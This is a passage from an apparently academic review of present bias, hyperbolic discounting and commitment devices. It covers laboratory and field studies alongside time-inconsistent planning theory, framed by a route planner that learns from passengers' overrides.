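Whether people reverse their preferences depends on the reward. Ainslie notes that they did not reverse when experimenters paid them small amounts of money during a single session. They regularly do reverse when the reward is relief from a loud noise, or money that is weeks, months or years away. A doughnut a few minutes away is probably more like relief from noise than like the small payments, because the person enjoys it as soon as they get it.

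Most of these experiments vary the delays in the questions without waiting for the dates to arrive. Someone might prefer $10 today to $11 next week, but also prefer $11 in five weeks to $10 in four. This person treats near and far delays unequally, but an experimenter has to ask again in four weeks to find out whether they will change their mind. Halevy did this in *Time Consistency* (2015). At least half of his subjects stuck to their earlier choices, and a quarter of those who did had treated near and far delays unequally. About half of those who changed their minds had treated near and far delays alike, so something other than the shape of their discounting must have caused the change.

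A planner that took its prior for k from a questionnaire would therefore prepare detours for some people who keep their plans and fail to predict that others will abandon theirs. Overrides are better evidence in this respect because they happen while time is actually passing.

### Work and money

Money is an awkward reward for these experiments because someone who takes $100 today need not spend it today, and someone who can borrow cheaply has no reason to take a smaller sum early. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger used tedious work instead in *Working Over Time* (2013, published in a journal in 2015), since people can't save or borrow an hour of typing.

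The experiment lasted seven weeks and enrolled 102 students, 80 of whom were included in the analysis. The students transcribed blurry Greek letters and cleared rows in Tetris, taking just under a minute per task. In week one, they divided tasks between weeks two and three at five exchange rates. For example, doing one task in week two might save them half a task or one and a half tasks in week three. In week two they divided the same work again, and then had to carry out one choice drawn at random from both weeks. Everyone who finished was paid $100 in week seven, however they had divided the tasks.

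The students assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week two when planning ahead, but only 24.1 when that week came, a cut of 9 per cent. Augenblick and colleagues estimated β at 0.89 for the tasks. The same students divided $20 between dates several weeks apart, with immediate cash in the laboratory as one option. The estimate of β for money was 0.97 or 0.99, depending on which delays were included.

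Augenblick and colleagues classified 56 per cent of the students as present-biased about work and 33 per cent as present-biased about money, and the two estimates were almost uncorrelated (−0.05). A planner would have learned almost nothing from someone's savings record about how they behave when the reward is a meal.

With a β of 0.89, the value gap in this task is also small. At an exchange rate of one to one, and with the disutility of effort that Augenblick and colleagues estimated, the average student plans 25 tasks for each week. When the first week's workday arrives, they would rather do 21.5 tasks then and 28.5 the next week. By their valuation that day, the change is worth about a fifth of a task, or ten seconds of work. If a planner had proposed the even split and overriding it had taken more than ten seconds of work, the average student would have let it stand. In the restaurant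 example, no such small adjustment is possible, because the person either stops for doughnuts or does not.

These results don't give a value of k for the restaurant grid. A weight of 0.89 at a delay of one week corresponds to a k of about 0.13 per week. The passenger's k of 2 is per step, so if a step takes a minute, they would give a reward one week away a weight of about one twenty-thousandth. No single hyperbola describes both the laboratory result and the passenger, so a designer would have to measure k on the time scale of the journey.

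Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of β from 28 articles whose subjects divided money or work between two dates. People are present-biased on average, but the estimates vary a great deal. Many are statistically indistinguishable from 1, and researchers have modestly over-reported present bias. The type of reward explains more of the variation than anything else, though it explains less after a correction for selective reporting. There is also much less evidence on work than on money. Of the 36 studies with estimates that Imai and colleagues describe, 29 used money and 8 used effort.

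In the studies with money, the estimate of present bias also depends on how soon the earliest payment arrives. Imai and colleagues cite an experiment by Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially weakened present bias. *How Soon is Now?* reports a similar test with 494 people in Kenya, who received same-day payments either straight after the session or at the close of business. Present bias appeared only with the immediate payments. Immediate payment can't be sufficient to produce it, however, since Augenblick and colleagues paid their students cash on the spot and still found little bias. But if a delay of a few hours does weaken present bias, the best time to ask a passenger about dinner is before they leave home.

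Most such experiments draw their subjects from a few countries. Ruggeri and colleagues, in *The Globalizability of Temporal Discounting* (2022), asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between sums of money at different dates. They tested for present bias and four other departures from exponential discounting, and found them at consistent rates across the sample. People on lower incomes did not differ significantly from others, but economic inequality and the wider financial environment correlated with how people chose. Taking the money now can be prudent where prices rise fast or banks fail, and a planner given only the choices would attribute that prudence to a high discount rate, k.

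### How well people foresee their own choices

The machine-optimistic passenger is naive, so it matters how naive real people are. Economists measure naivety with a second parameter, β̂, the β a person expects to have when the time comes. A completely naive person has β̂ = 1, and a completely sophisticated person has β̂ = β.

Augenblick and Rabin, in *An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (2019), had people choose how much to work at various wages and predict what they would choose on later dates. They estimated β at between 0.81 and 0.84 and β̂, people's belief about their own future β, at between 1.00 and 1.01, which means subjects were completely naive about their present bias. Fedyk (2024) used a similar design and also found that subjects expected no present bias in themselves. But they put other people's β at 0.87, close to their own true value of 0.82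 to 0.86.

Both designs paid for work on a later date, so they could not separate bias about work from bias about money. Cerrone and colleagues (2026) separated them by running an online experiment on three consecutive days and paying for everything on the third. On the first two days, work could be immediate while payment was still to come, and on the third both were immediate. They recruited 138 people and based their estimates on 80. These people assigned 14 per cent more tasks to a future day than to the present one, and predicted about three-quarters of that difference. Estimates for work ranged from 0.70 to 0.79 for β and from 0.80 to 0.88 for β̂. The study found no significant present bias about money.

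These figures determine whether a person does seven hours of work on 1 April or postpones it and does eight hours on 15 April. The person postpones if 8β is below 7, and expects to postpone if 8β̂ is below 7.

| Estimates | 8β | 8β̂ | On 1 April | Expected beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augenblick and Rabin | 6.5 to 6.7 | 8.0 to 8.1 | postpones | to work on time |
| Fedyk | 6.6 to 6.9 | 8.2 to 8.4 | postpones | to work on time |
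| Cerrone and colleagues, long-run discounting estimated | 5.6 | 6.4 | postpones | to postpone |
| Cerrone and colleagues, no long-run discounting | 6.3 | 7.0 | postpones | to work on time, by a hair |

The last two rows come from the same data. For any given choice, a partially aware person therefore either foresees the reversal or does not, and a small change in β̂ can determine which.

The case for partial sophistication is also weaker than the point estimates suggest. When Cerrone and colleagues let work and money have separate parameters, they could neither reject complete naivety about work nor show that β̂ differed from β. Predicting a day ahead is also easier than predicting a week ahead, and a prediction earned its 20p bonus if it was within two jobs of the actual number, as 87 per cent were. Still, 59 of 77 participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias about work,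 so passengers like Beth, from whom the restaurant planner could not learn, may be common.

Unlike Augenblick and colleagues, Cerrone and colleagues found that people with a strong bias about work also had a strong bias about money, with a correlation of 0.77. Part of this correlation may come from their method. They estimated both parameters from the same choices about work, where a higher value of one can offset a higher value of the other, so errors in the two will tend to move together. Augenblick and colleagues avoided this problem by running a separate experiment for money.

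### Doubt about whether the reward will come

Hyperbolic discounting can come from sensible caution, as Sozou showed in *On Hyperbolic Discounting and Uncertain Hazard Rates* (1998). Suppose a promised reward may vanish at a constant rate h, so the chance that it is still there after a delay t is e^(−ht). A person who knows h, and has no other reason to discount, will discount exponentially, but one who does not know h has to average over its possible values. If h follows an exponential distribution with mean k, the average of e^(−ht) is the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt). Çelikok and colleagues used the same mixture of exponentials, with λ = e^(−h), to calculate Q-values.

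But this person learns from each day the offer survives, which is evidence that h is low. After s days, their mean estimate of h has fallen from k to k/(1 + ks). With k = 1, the mean is 1/31 after 30 days. The $110 due tomorrow is then worth 110/(1 + 1/31), or $106.56, which is still more than the $100 available that day, so the person waits as planned. This kind of caution could explain why some of Halevy's subjects treated near and far delays unequally but never changed their minds. It does not explain why anyone abandons a plan, and a planner that gave such a person a detour would waste their time.

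Doubts are more troublesome when waiting does not settle them. Take a passenger with k = 0.5, who would walk past the doughnuts if they were sure of the vegan meal. Suppose they think there is an even chance that the restaurant is closed, in which case they will get nothing. Four steps before the fork, the meal is worth 0.89 to them and the doughnuts 0.36, so they set out for the meal. At the fork, the meal is worth 1.33 and the doughnuts 1.67, so with c = 0.3 they override.

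A planner that assumes the passenger is confident will infer that k is between 1.2 and 8.6 and propose the detour next time. The passenger will accept because the gap is only 0.13, so nothing will contradict the planner's estimate. A phone call to the restaurant would have been better because it would have removed the doubt. The meal would then be worth 2.67 at the fork, and the passenger would stay on the direct route.

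People also seem to value certainty for its own sake. Augenblick and colleagues describe an experiment by Andreoni and Sprenger in which people preferred a certain early payment to a later one with an 80 per cent chance of arriving. When the early payment had a 50 per cent chance and the later one a 40 per cent chance, the same ratio, people became more patient. Estimates of k based on choices between a certain payment now and a promised one later may therefore partly reflect a preference for certainty.

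Reddinger (2025) tested the same idea with work. His participants divided thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing once two days ahead and once when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. Most experiments, including those of Augenblick and colleagues and Cerrone and colleagues, carry out only one choice drawn at random from many, so they may understate the bias of someone outside a doughnut shop, whose choice is certain to take effect. Uncertainty can thus raise or lower a planner's estimate of k, depending on whether it applies to the later reward or to the whole choice.

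### When a delay is hard to value

Enke, Graeber and Oprea make a more radical objection in *Complexity and Time*. They asked people to value immediate payments that the experimenters had first shrunk by repeated discounting. Nobody had to wait, so patience was irrelevant. Yet the answers showed the same anomalies as answers about delayed money, including what looked like extreme impatience over short delays, and people's arithmetic mistakes strongly predicted their choices about time.

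A made-up case shows how this could happen. Suppose a person's true weights are exponential, with λ = 0.9, but they find the calculation difficult and use a weight halfway between the correct one and 0.5. A reward available now needs no calculation and keeps its weight of 1. At a delay of one step the person uses 0.70 instead of 0.90, and at ten and eleven steps they use 0.424 and 0.407. They will ask for 43 per cent more to wait from now until the next step, but only 4 per cent more to wait from the tenth step to the eleventh. With their true weights, they would ask for 11 per cent more in both cases.

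A person who is bad at valuing delays does abandon plans, unlike the cautious person who learns by waiting. A planner could fit a discount rate k to these reversals and predict the next override fairly well, but it would go wrong in choosing the remedy. This person may need only a clearer comparison, such as a reminder of how they felt after each of the last ten dinners. The same reminder wouldn't stop someone who values the present for its own sake from going in for doughnuts.

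Experiments on work give some reason to think that confusion does not fully explain why people revise their plans. In the fourth week of Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, students could choose whether their advance plan or their later revision would have a 90 per cent chance of counting. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 favoured the plan. Their β was 0.84, against 0.97 for the rest. Students who had merely misjudged the work, or were unsure how busy they would be, should have wanted to keep the freedom to revise. But the wish to commit was weak, since 91 per cent declined to favour the plan when it cost them 25 cents.

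Optimism may also explain why people make inconsistent choices over time. In *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, Gibson and colleagues distinguished it from present bias by how people respond to information about their own past choices. Their results rule out present bias as the only source of inconsistency and are consistent with optimism. They also suggest that showing people their own record can reduce procrastination, and a planner that stores every trip already has that record.

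Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that hunger and arousal also change how impatient people are. An override on the way to lunch may therefore be a poor guide to the same passenger's preferences after lunch.

The planner can separate some of these explanations by experiment. On some trips it can confirm that the restaurant is open, and on others it can show the comparison, checking each time whether the overrides stop. If they continue in both cases, a steep k becomes the better explanation. If the planner varies only the route, as in the restaurant simulations, it records all of these people as steep discounters.

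### When people accept a machine's proposal

Under the override rule, it doesn't matter who or what made the proposal, how often earlier proposals were bad, or whether the proposal came with an explanation, unless these change the value gap or the cost.

Some evidence supports the idea that people check an AI's answer only when the benefit is worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which a total of 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How readily people accepted its wrong answers depended on the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake.

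However, the effort of checking is a different cost from c. The passenger in the grid always knows their own best option and the value of the proposal, so they never need to check anything. Suppose instead that working this out costs v, and that the passenger thinks there is a probability p that the proposal leaves them worse off by g. Checking is then worthwhile only if

p(g − c) > v.

For the direct route at the fork, g = 0.54. If c = 0.2 and v = 0.1, the passenger checks only when p is above 0.29. After a run of good proposals, p may fall below that, and the passenger will stop checking. They will then let through a proposal they should reject under the override rule, and the planner will wrongly infer that they are patient or that their c is above 0.54. One bad surprise may raise p enough for them to start checking again, and the planner will then receive a burst of overrides even though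 the passenger's k and c have not changed.

Trust and past errors can therefore matter even to a person who weighs everything sensibly, but people also react to errors in ways that are harder to defend. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts, including mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it outperform a human forecaster. In a 2018 follow-up, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Being able to override may therefore make people more willing to accept proposals, which is encouraging for the propose-and-override arrangement, although its mathematics does not include this effect.

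The aversion is not universal. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice, described as coming either from an algorithm or from other people. Participants generally gave it more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The value gap was the same in both cases because the advice was the same, so a fixed c cannot account for this result either.

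Explanations may also lead people to accept more recommendations without helping them judge which ones to accept. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that people who received an explanation were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. If a planner explained its detours, more passengers would take them, including patient ones who didn't need to. The planner would also learn less from each acceptance.

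In *When Suboptimal Rules* (2015), Elmalech and colleagues found across two decision tasks that an adviser which always recommended the best strategy did not necessarily improve people's results the most. When the best strategy was counter-intuitive, a somewhat worse but more intuitive recommendation could leave people better off, because they followed it. In an invented example, people get 5 whenever they ignore advice. If they follow advice worth 10 only 40 per cent of the time, they average 7. If they follow advice worth 9 in 90 per cent of cases, they average 8.6.

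The same reasoning supports the detour in the restaurant grid, which is slightly worse than the direct route and is worth taking only because the passenger stays on it. But Elmalech and colleagues recommend departing from the best advice according to how unintuitive it is, and a detour away from the restaurant is less intuitive than the direct route. A passenger who cannot see the point of the detour might therefore reject it, however small the difference in value.

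Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often. A falling c would explain only the interruptions, and rising trust only the automatic approval. People who know a system probably stop examining each proposal and watch for signs of trouble instead. Because the data come from everyday use and not an experiment, differences between the people who kept using the agent and those who gave up may account for some of the change.

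None of these studies measured how the same people discount. Experimenters could easily adapt the work experiment of Augenblick and colleagues to do this. They could estimate each person's β in the first weeks, then have a planner propose the even split on the day and require a few seconds of extra typing to change it. The override rule predicts that the average student would change the split if that took five seconds of typing, but not if it took twenty. The experimenters could then have the planner make an obvious mistake on an unrelated proposal and offer the even split again. If people who had accepted it at twenty seconds now rejected it, the planner would be wrong to treat the cost c as constant.

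## Restricting choices in advance: theory and field trials

The restaurant planner could not help steep discounters with a low override cost c, because they rejected every proposal that kept them out of the doughnut shop. Locking the shop or charging for entry, an older remedy, would still work on them. People sometimes impose such restrictions on themselves, as commitment devices. Computer scientists have studied which choices a designer should remove and how hard that is to work out.

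### Choosing a path one task at a time

Most of this theory uses a model from *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014), which represents a project as a *task graph*. Each point in the graph is a state of progress, each arrow is a task with a cost, and the person has to get from the start to the goal. At every state they compare all the paths to the goal and choose the one with the lowest

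cost of the next task + β × (cost of all the tasks after it).

They do the next task on that path and then choose again. This models a naive person with present bias and no other discounting. If reaching the goal earns a reward r, they continue only while the perceived cost is at most βr. The reward is also multiplied by β because it always comes after the next task.

*Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives the example of a girl who will get one euro for washing the family car. The car gets dirtier, so washing it on day i takes effort equivalent to i/50 euros. Waiting takes no effort, and her β is 1/3, so the euro always seems worth 0.333 euros to her.

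| Day | Cost of washing today | Perceived cost of washing tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| 16 | 0.320 | 0.113 |
| 17 | 0.340 | 0.120 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 0.340 |

Each day she would rather wash the car tomorrow, so she keeps waiting. On day 50, even washing it tomorrow seems like more trouble than the euro is worth, and she gives up. A larger reward would not make her start sooner, because she would still put the job off until the last possible day.

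A deadline works better. With a deadline on day 16, she washes the car that day, because 0.320 is less than 0.333. A deadline on day 17 is too late. The family may not care which day she does it, but a deadline on day 16 takes her sixteen times as much effort as a deadline on day 1. So a restriction that gets a task done is not always the best one for the person doing it.

### How much effort procrastination can waste

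Kleinberg and Oren also asked how much more effort a present-biased person who must eventually reach the goal can spend than the easiest path requires. Suppose β is 1/2, waiting takes no effort, and the effort needed to finish starts at 1 unit and grows by a factor of 1.9 each day. Finishing tomorrow always seems to take 0.95 times as much effort as finishing today, so the person waits. After ten days, finishing takes 613 units.

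The graph in this example is what Kleinberg and Oren call a *fan*, a chain of states that each have their own direct way to finish. They proved that when the waste grows exponentially with the size of the graph, the graph must contain a large fan, possibly after merging some neighbouring states. Tang, Teng and colleagues (2014) proved an exact bound in *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning*. If a graph contains no fan with m states in its chain, the person's total cost is at most (1/β)^(m−2) times the lowest possible cost, and some graphs reach that limit.

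For m = 4, the limit is 4 when β is 1/2, but only 1.26 when β is 0.89, the value Augenblick and colleagues estimated for tedious work in the laboratory. With this milder bias, m has to reach 22 before the limit exceeds 10. These are worst cases, and real costs seldom grow at exactly the most harmful rate, but they suggest that a mildly biased person is at greater risk from a task they can put off every day than from a single doughnut shop on the way to dinner. Deadlines help by limiting how many times the person can put the task off.

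These limits assume that β stays the same. *Present-Biased Optimization* (2020) describes a later extension in which β varies randomly from step to step. The worst-case waste can then be exponential or bounded by a constant, depending on how β is distributed.

Another of Kleinberg and Oren's results would help a planner that has to learn about the person. As β goes from 0 to 1, people take at most as many different paths through a graph as it has arrows. A project with 30 possible tasks therefore produces at most 30 kinds of behaviour, and the designer only needs to know which kind a person shows. The restaurant planner's simulated partners fell into a few classes for a similar reason.

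### Leaving an option open as bait

The obvious way to make someone follow a path is to remove all the others, but this can fail. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2024), in *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?*, show why with a doctoral student whose β is 1/3. Her degree is worth 24, so it always seems worth 8. She must first do a project that costs 6, and can then finish in three ways:

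| Route after the first project | Costs of the remaining projects | Perceived cost at the start | Perceived cost after the first project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 3.33 |
| Supervisor's favourite | 1, 6 | 8.33 | 3 |
| Longest | 1, 3, 7 | 9.67 | 4.33 |

She plans to take the route that requires the least effort. After the first project, her supervisor's favourite looks better because its next task takes only 1 unit of effort. After that task, she faces the project her supervisor cares about, which takes 6. The longest route now seems to take 3 + 7/3 = 5.33, so she switches again and uses 17 units in total, when she could have used 12.

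If the supervisor allows only his favourite route, she never starts, because 8.33 is more than 8. If he instead removes only the option of switching to the longest route at the end, she starts out planning to take the easiest route, changes her mind once, and does the project he wanted. The easiest route has to stay available even though she never takes it.

Kleinberg and Oren found this effect surprising and noted that it can amount to deception. They also describe a more benign case, in which someone takes up the violin believing they will put in the work to become a concert violinist. The person never becomes one, but gets lasting value from having learned to play.

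Sometimes a designer has to add an option as well as remove one. Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, describe an engineer with β = 1/2 who plans to skip a critical evaluation. His team lead removes the shortcut, but he then chooses a simplified route that also skips the evaluation. If she also adds an easy step from the simplified route back to the thorough one, he starts on the simplified route, takes the new step and completes the evaluation.

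### How hard the best restriction is to find

A computer can easily check whether a person will finish a given project by simulating their choices. Finding a set of options to remove so that the person reaches the goal for a given reward is much harder. Tang and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard.

A designer might accept removals that require a somewhat larger reward than necessary. Albers and Kraft found an efficient method that never needs more than 1 + √n times the smallest sufficient reward, where n is the number of states, or 11 times for 100 states. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a factor of √n/4 or better unless P = NP, and later raised this bound to √n/3.

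If the designer also wants the person to do particular tasks, the simplest method is to try every set of removals up to some size. With 50 arrows and at most three removals, that means 20,876 sets, which a computer can check easily. The number of sets grows quickly as more removals are allowed, and 2024 work by Belova and colleagues makes it very unlikely that any method avoids this growth in general, even when the designer prescribes only one task. An efficient method exists if both the number of removals and the longest possible sequence of tasks are small.

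Belova and colleagues (2026) allow additions as well as removals, and find that the problem stays NP-hard even when the graph has treewidth 2. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from a tree, in which only one path connects any two points, so these graphs are very simple. Their main algorithm is efficient when the treewidth is low and the remaining paths to the goal have few different total costs. They argue that projects designed by people often have this structure, but they did not test the claim on real projects.

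The hardness results are not a serious obstacle for a short journey or a course with a few assignments. They matter more for an automated system that tries to restructure a large organisation's work or months of somebody's life.

### Rewards that nobody claims and penalties that nobody pays

A designer can place rewards along the way instead of removing options. Tang and colleagues proved that minimising the total reward placed is NP-hard. If only the rewards a person collects count towards the budget, the designer can sometimes pay nothing. In Albers and Kraft's example, washing the car now takes effort worth 1 euro, and the family offers the girl 10 euros if she also tidies her room afterwards, which takes effort worth 6 euros. At the start, she counts later effort and rewards at a third of their value, so the whole plan seems to cost 1 + (6 − 10)/3 = −0.33 euros, a small gain, and she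 washes the car. Tidying the room then counts as the full 6 euros of effort, while the 10-euro reward seems worth only 3.33. She stops, and the family has a clean car without having paid her.

Penalties are easier to design well than removals. *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017) lets the designer add a penalty to any task. A large enough penalty works like a ban, so penalties can do everything that removals can. With penalties, the reward needed to motivate the person can also be smaller, by a factor of up to 1/β. This is because a naive person counts a fee on today's shortcut in full, but counts the same fee tomorrow only β times as much. The person therefore stays on the main path today, expecting to take the shortcut tomorrow, and does the same the next day.

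Albers and Kraft also give an efficient method that needs at most about twice the smallest sufficient reward, and prove that getting within about 8 per cent of that minimum is NP-hard. One of their constructions chooses a path and puts a fee on every way of leaving it, each just large enough to make leaving look worse than staying. The person follows the path to the end and never pays. For this to work, the designer must know β and the costs. Someone who leaves for an unexpected reason will pay the fee.

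A penalty, like the override cost c in the restaurant model, makes it less attractive to leave the proposed path. But the designer chooses the penalty and can attach it to a single tempting option, while the planner cannot change c.

### A designer who does not know β

A small mistake about β can change which restriction a person needs. In *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (Albers and Kraft, 2017), two runners have two weeks to train for a race. An easy workout takes 1 unit of effort in either week, while a hard one takes 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race then takes 13 units after two easy workouts, 1 after two hard ones, and 16 after one of each. Finishing is worth 27 in the same units.

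To a runner with β = 0.49, the easy programme seems to cost 1 + 0.49 × 14 = 7.86 and the hard one 3 + 0.49 × 10 = 7.90, so the runner chooses the easy one and finishes the race. To a less biased runner, with β = 0.51, they seem to cost 8.14 and 8.10, so this runner starts on the hard one. In the second week, switching to the easy workout seems to cost 9.16 and staying with the hard one 9.51, so this runner switches. The race now costs 16, but the reward seems worth only 13.77, and the runner quits. A fee of 0.5 for switching keeps this runner on the hard programme and does not affect the other runner.

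Albers and Kraft generalised this to any task graph and any range of β. If each person's β is fixed but unknown, some set of penalties works for everyone in the range and requires at most twice the reward needed with penalties designed for a single known β. If β can change from step to step, the factor is at most 1 plus the ratio of the highest β to the lowest, so it is at most 3 for a person whose β varies between 0.45 and 0.9.

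A designer of penalties therefore does not need to learn β if the designer can offer a larger reward. The restaurant planner cannot, so it has to learn k from overrides.

Dividing a task differently can also help people whose β is unknown, without banning or charging for anything. Kleinberg and Oren considered a population with β spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a task costs 12 and its reward is 16, only the quarter with β of at least 0.75 will do it in one go. If the designer splits it into a first step of 4 and a second step of 8, the half with β of at least 0.5 complete both steps and nobody else starts. The best division into four steps raises the share who finish to 71 per cent.

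### When flexibility is worth keeping

In the task-graph model, the person learns nothing new after making the plan, so every change of mind comes from present bias. Outside the model, someone may withdraw their savings because of temptation or because the roof has started to leak. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) analyses how much choice people should leave themselves when they expect both temptation and new information about their needs.

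In their basic model, a person has a fixed sum to divide between spending now and saving. A number θ describes how much they need the money now, and nobody else can observe it. When the time comes, they maximise

θ × (value of spending) + β × (value of saving).

Beforehand, they would have wanted to maximise the same expression without β. The problem is to decide in advance which divisions of the money to allow, knowing that the later choice will be biased but also better informed.

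Suppose they have 100 to divide, the value of any amount is its logarithm, and θ is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2. Judged beforehand, they should spend 44 if the need is low and 55 if it is high. With β = 0.6 and no restriction, they would spend 57 or 67. The best rule depends on β:

| Present bias β | Best rule in this example |
|---|---|
| Above about 0.82 | Allow only 44 and 55; the person picks the right one |
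| Between 0.67 and about 0.82 | Allow two amounts, with the larger one above 55 |
| Below 0.67 | Allow one amount, 50 |

In the middle range, a person with a low need would be tempted to take 55. The rule prevents this by making the larger amount so large, and leaving so little in savings, that they prefer the smaller amount. With a stronger bias, the harm from this distortion outweighs the benefit of knowing the person's need, so the best rule ignores the need. The lower threshold is the ratio of the two values of θ, here 0.8/1.2. If people's needs vary more, this ratio is lower, so keeping some choice is worthwhile even for someone with a strong bias.

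When θ can take any value in a range, Amador and colleagues find that everyone whose need is above some level should face the same spending limit. Without a limit, people with the highest needs would spend more than they would have approved in advance under any circumstances, so there is no reason to let them spend more than the others. If the distribution of needs meets a certain condition, the best rule is to require a minimum amount of savings and leave people free to choose above it.

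All this follows because only the person can tell whether the need is real. If an outsider could verify this, the person could agree in advance to spend more only when the need was real, and temptation would do no harm.

### Locked savings and smokers' deposits

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin designed a savings account with the Green Bank of Caraga in the Philippines and tested it in a randomised trial, reported in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006). Clients chose a date or an amount and could not withdraw their money until they reached it. The bank allowed exceptions for a documented medical emergency, death in the family or move away from the area, but nobody used them in the first six months. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction on withdrawals was its main distinguishing feature, although clients also named a savings goal and could buy a locked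 money box.

Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 1,777 current or former clients and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Of those, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, savings at the bank had risen by 81 percentage points more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. The difference was modest in money terms, about 411 pesos or $8 per person, but this average includes the majority who never opened an account. The account restricted withdrawals but did not require further deposits, and Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that summarised the trial, reports that only about half of the clients had deposited money in it after twelve months.

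Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a stronger commitment in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*. Smokers in the Philippines could deposit their own money for six months and then take a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the contract accepted. Smokers who received the offer, including those who declined, were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 percentage points.

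More people use limits when they can easily adjust them. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some participants in the United States an app for setting daily limits on their own phone use. Most used it, and access to it reduced their time on social media and similar apps by about 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use.

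The experiment also included something close to an override cost. Some participants who reached a limit could get more time after a delay, whose length the experimenters varied at random. Others had to wait until the next day. A designer could use the same method to measure how large c has to be before people keep to their plans, and how often a long delay stops someone who has a good reason to use the phone.

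### Penalties that are too small

People who underestimate their own bias may choose a penalty that is too weak to change their behaviour. Suppose a person must do either seven hours of work on 1 April or eight hours on 15 April. Their true β is 0.7 but they expect it to be 0.8, which is close to one pair of laboratory estimates. They can agree in advance to do extra work on 1 April if they postpone the job.

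They expect the later job to feel like 6.4 hours, so a penalty of one hour seems enough. When the day comes, the later job feels like 5.6 hours, so postponing feels like 6.6 hours with the penalty, which is still less than 7. They postpone and end up working nine hours, one more than they would have worked without the contract. A penalty of an hour and a half would have kept them to the plan, but a person who might have a real reason to postpone has some incentive to keep the penalty small.

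*When Commitment Fails* reports a savings trial in the Philippines in which clients agreed to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for defaulting. The average effect on savings was large, roughly three times that of an account that only restricted withdrawals. But 55 per cent of the clients defaulted and incurred the penalty, so an average gain can hide people whom the commitment made worse off. Many clients may have chosen penalties too weak to keep them saving. Some may instead have defaulted because of sudden expenses, and an observer who sees only a missed payment cannot tell the two cases apart.

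### Whether taking a commitment shows self-knowledge

A naive person sees no need for a commitment device, so accepting one should be a sign of foresight. Ashraf and colleagues found some support for this. Women who showed preference reversals in hypothetical questions were significantly more likely to open the locked account. The effect for men was similar but not statistically significant. Ashraf and colleagues argue that noise in the answers, or uncertainty about the future, would not have made people want commitment.

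Carrera, Royer and colleagues cast doubt on this interpretation in *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022). They offered 1,248 gym members contracts that penalized going too rarely and contracts that penalized going too often. Many people accepted a contract to go more often, and they did exercise more. But about half of them also accepted a contract to go less often. A person who understands their own self-control problem should not usually want both.

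The study also measured people's actual and perceived present bias separately, and found little connection between either one and accepting a contract. When Carrera and colleagues gave people information that made them more aware of their bias, demand for the contracts fell. Their model implies that offering the contracts left people worse off on average, and that a simple payment for each visit would have increased exercise by the same amount more efficiently.

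This is stronger evidence about self-knowledge than the savings trial, because it compares commitment and bias in the same activity and includes a contract that almost nobody should want. It also weakens the test suggested earlier for distinguishing Carol from Dan, the gym members who behave identically but value exercise differently. If people accept contracts by mistake or to be agreeable, Dan may accept a binding membership too. A planner could also offer the opposite contract and ignore the answers of anyone who accepts both.

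### When the person has a good reason to change their mind

A planner that removes no options can help people who would never sign up for a restriction, and the low take-up of the savings account and the smoking contract suggests that this matters. But the planner needs a suitable detour, a passenger who finds overriding burdensome enough, and time to learn k and c. A designer of restrictions needs to know which options to close, roughly how biased the person is, and either the person's consent or the power to impose the restrictions without it.

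The two also differ when circumstances change. Suppose a passenger has k = 2 and c = 0.3, and the planner proposes the detour four steps before the fork, as in the earlier example. Just then, the passenger learns that an old friend is in the doughnut shop. Meeting the friend would be worth F on arrival, in addition to the doughnuts. By the long-run criterion, the vegan meal is worth 10 and the doughnut shop is now worth F, so the passenger should go to the shop if F is above 10.

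The passenger overrides the detour if

F/11 + 0.14 − 0.43 > 0.3,

which means if F is above about 6.4. They therefore go whenever they have a good enough reason, and sometimes when the reason is not quite good enough. A lock on the shop would keep them out in every case. A fee would let them in if F were large enough, but they would have to pay it even on the evenings when going was right. An exception for emergencies only helps when someone else can check the reason, as the bank could with a hospital bill.

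The planner's advantage depends on c. If c were 2, the passenger would override only if F were above about 25, and would miss many evenings when they should have gone. They could still override, but for most purposes the effect would be the same as if they couldn't.

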